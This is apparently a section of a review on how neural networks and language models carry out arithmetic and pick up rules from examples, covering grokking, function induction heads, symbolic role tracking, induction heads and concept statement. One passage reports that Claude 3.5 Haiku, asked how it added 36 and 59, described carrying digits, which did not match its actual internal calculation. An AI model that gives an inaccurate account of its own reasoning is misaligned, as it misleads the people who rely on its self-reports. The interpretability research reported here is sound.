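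The two algorithms are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a formula based on either one explains 81% of the variation in artificial outputs made from the other. A better test is whether the score for the right answer depends on a − b, as it does in a pizza network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both algorithms, at a higher level, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

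Researchers can also miss a rule because they are using the wrong coordinates, so failing to find a rule is weaker evidence than finding one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses the right coordinates for networks that have learned modular multiplication, and shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis designed for addition had made the networks seem to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition.

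### How language models add

Language models also learn to add, but from text about many other things. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the arithmetic accuracy of the models it studied to a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. None of these neurons computes the sum, but together they usually produce the right answer.

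*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the total and another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

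The model's explanation was a correct rule for addition but not a description of its own calculation. This limits what researchers can learn from the rules models state about ARC puzzles, even when the rule and the answer agree. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, and learn to do the arithmetic separately.

Combining an estimate with a last digit can be reliable. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, only 95 fits. The method is exact as long as the estimate always narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers. That is achievable for two-digit sums but much harder for forty-digit ones, whereas carrying works at any length.

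*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues instead that several language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method like the circular one. The accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to the last digit repeats its response every ten numbers, as a circle with ten positions would. These studies all used models that are now old, and newer ones may add differently.

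### Where a model stores "add one"

The addition rule is in a model's weights before it reads the question, but a rule given by examples has to form while the model reads. Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that models can condense such examples into a single vector, called a function vector. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, carry it to the query. If researchers add the vector for "country to capital" to the model's activity on a prompt without examples, the model tends to answer "Australia" with "Canberra". Like the single directions that fine-tuning can add, the vector selects something the model can already do.

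Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six language models on a rule with an unfamiliar step. Given 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, the model should answer 7 to 3 + 3. All six could do this to some extent and improved with more examples. They couldn't copy the right answer because it never appeared among the examples in this test.

To find out how, the researchers compared prompts with off-by-one sums to prompts with ordinary sums in Google's Gemma-2 9B. They copied activations from the ordinary prompt along one path at a time and measured how far the model moved from 7 towards 6. This led them to three groups of attention heads:

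1. At each example's answer, such as the 3 in 1 + 1 = 3, one group looks back at the equals sign, where the model had been preparing to answer 2. Ye and colleagues think that these heads register the difference.
2. At the final equals sign, a second group looks back at the earlier answers and adds the "+1" to the model's activity. The researchers call these function induction heads.
3. In the last two layers, a third group seems to combine the information into an answer.

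The main test was an interchange intervention on six function induction heads. Given 16 examples, the model originally got 86% of off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

They then added the heads' outputs to an unrelated prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=". Each head contributed part of the function. For an input x, one head made x + 1 more likely, another made x − 1 less likely, and a third made all digits greater than x more likely. Nine heads together produced a clear "+1", including three that had shown only weak effects in the earlier search. This is good evidence that the heads carry the extra step rather than particular answers.

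The same heads help with other tasks in which the model has to shift its usual answer:

| Task | Usual answer | Shifted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | B | C |
| Caesar cipher, which shifts letters | c → c | c → e |
| Addition in base 8 | 25 + 16 = 41 | 25 + 16 = 43 |

Replacing the outputs of the six heads lowered accuracy on all four tasks. Gemma could still solve some of the letter tasks, so other heads must contribute to those.

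Base 8 also shows how a real mechanism can implement the wrong rule. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so its answers differ from base-10 answers only when the sum involves a carry in base 8. The table shows how often Gemma changed exactly the digits that needed changing after 32 examples.

| Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Right digits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93% |
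| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16% |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14% |

Gemma did well mainly where the ordinary answer was already right. It had learned a tendency to shift answers but not when to shift them. Its overall score on base 8 would not have shown this.

Ye and colleagues also found function induction heads in three other models. In Llama-2, they were different from the heads that carry function vectors for simple tasks, and they appeared in later layers, perhaps because the model has to add before it can shift. The circuit is incomplete, though, and because every task involves some kind of shift, the study doesn't show how a model would handle a rule with an unfamiliar structure.

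### Patterns without fixed words

A pattern such as ABA requires a model to track positions rather than particular words. After "cat dog cat" and "sun map sun", "pen cup" should continue with "pen". An ordinary induction head can't predict this, because it relies on what followed the current word earlier, and "cup" hasn't appeared before.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified three stages in Llama-3 70B. Attention heads in early layers label each word by its role, so that "pen" becomes A and "cup" becomes B. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that A comes next. Later heads retrieve the word with that role. The researchers supported this account by copying the heads' outputs between prompts and disabling the heads.

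The roles work much like variables in a program, because the same steps apply whatever the words are. This is closer to grammar-level evidence than anything researchers have found in networks trained on invented languages. It also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because it suggests that a network can learn something like a symbolic system without anyone building one in. But the patterns are very short, and the result doesn't show that the model could combine several such rules.

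### More induction heads, no better learning

Ordinary induction heads often appear in models that learn well from examples, but they are not necessarily a sign of that ability. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested what happens when training encourages these heads. They mixed copying exercises into ordinary text, most often early in training. In one version, each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. They compared models of up to a billion parameters while keeping the amount of computation the same.

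The exercises increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve learning from examples. Among the largest models, the best score on a set of standard benchmarks was 24.3 with exercises and 24.2 without. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the model trained only on ordinary text did best.

Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2% of heads in each layer that showed the strongest induction activity. This hurt performance more than disabling random heads, so the models relied at least partly on the induction heads. But the largest relative drop came in the models trained only on ordinary text. The exercises had apparently increased induction activity while making the models less dependent on any particular heads. Researchers who measured only the activity would have concluded that the models trained with the exercises relied on it most.

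### Stating a concept and using it

Another way to look for a rule is to test which parts of it a model can recover. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four language models 100 or 200 labelled cases, each with seven or eight attributes set to low, medium or high. The hidden concept depended on at most four of these attributes. For instance, it might require one to be high and another to be low or medium. The researchers ensured that only one concept fitted the examples, so a model couldn't be marked wrong for giving an equally good alternative.

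The models predicted the labels of new cases with 67–83% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of concept. When the researchers applied the models' stated concepts instead, accuracy was only 50–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model named exactly the right attributes. On average, the models listed about seven attributes, which was nearly all of the attributes available.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models parts of the answer as hints. When the hint contained the right attributes and levels, the models stated concepts joined by "and" correctly at least 97% of the time, but they only had to repeat the hint, because those two parts make up the whole concept. When the researchers added one wrong level for each attribute, performance fell for nearly every model and type of concept. The models seem to have relied on the hint without checking it against the examples.

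Training changed the picture. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on concepts that require at least a certain number of conditions to hold.

| Training | Concepts stated correctly | New cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% |
| Stating concepts only | 96% | 50% |
| Stating concepts and predicting labels | 97% | 98% |

The model trained only to state concepts could describe almost all of them, but its direct predictions were no better than guessing. It may have become less likely to answer in the right form, or it may have been unable to use a concept without first writing it down. The model trained on both tasks did well on both, including on "and" and "or" concepts that it had not trained on. But the researchers measured only what the models wrote, so they could not tell whether the same internal representation produced both the statement and the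 prediction. Changing an attribute inside the network and checking whether both outputs changed accordingly would help answer that.
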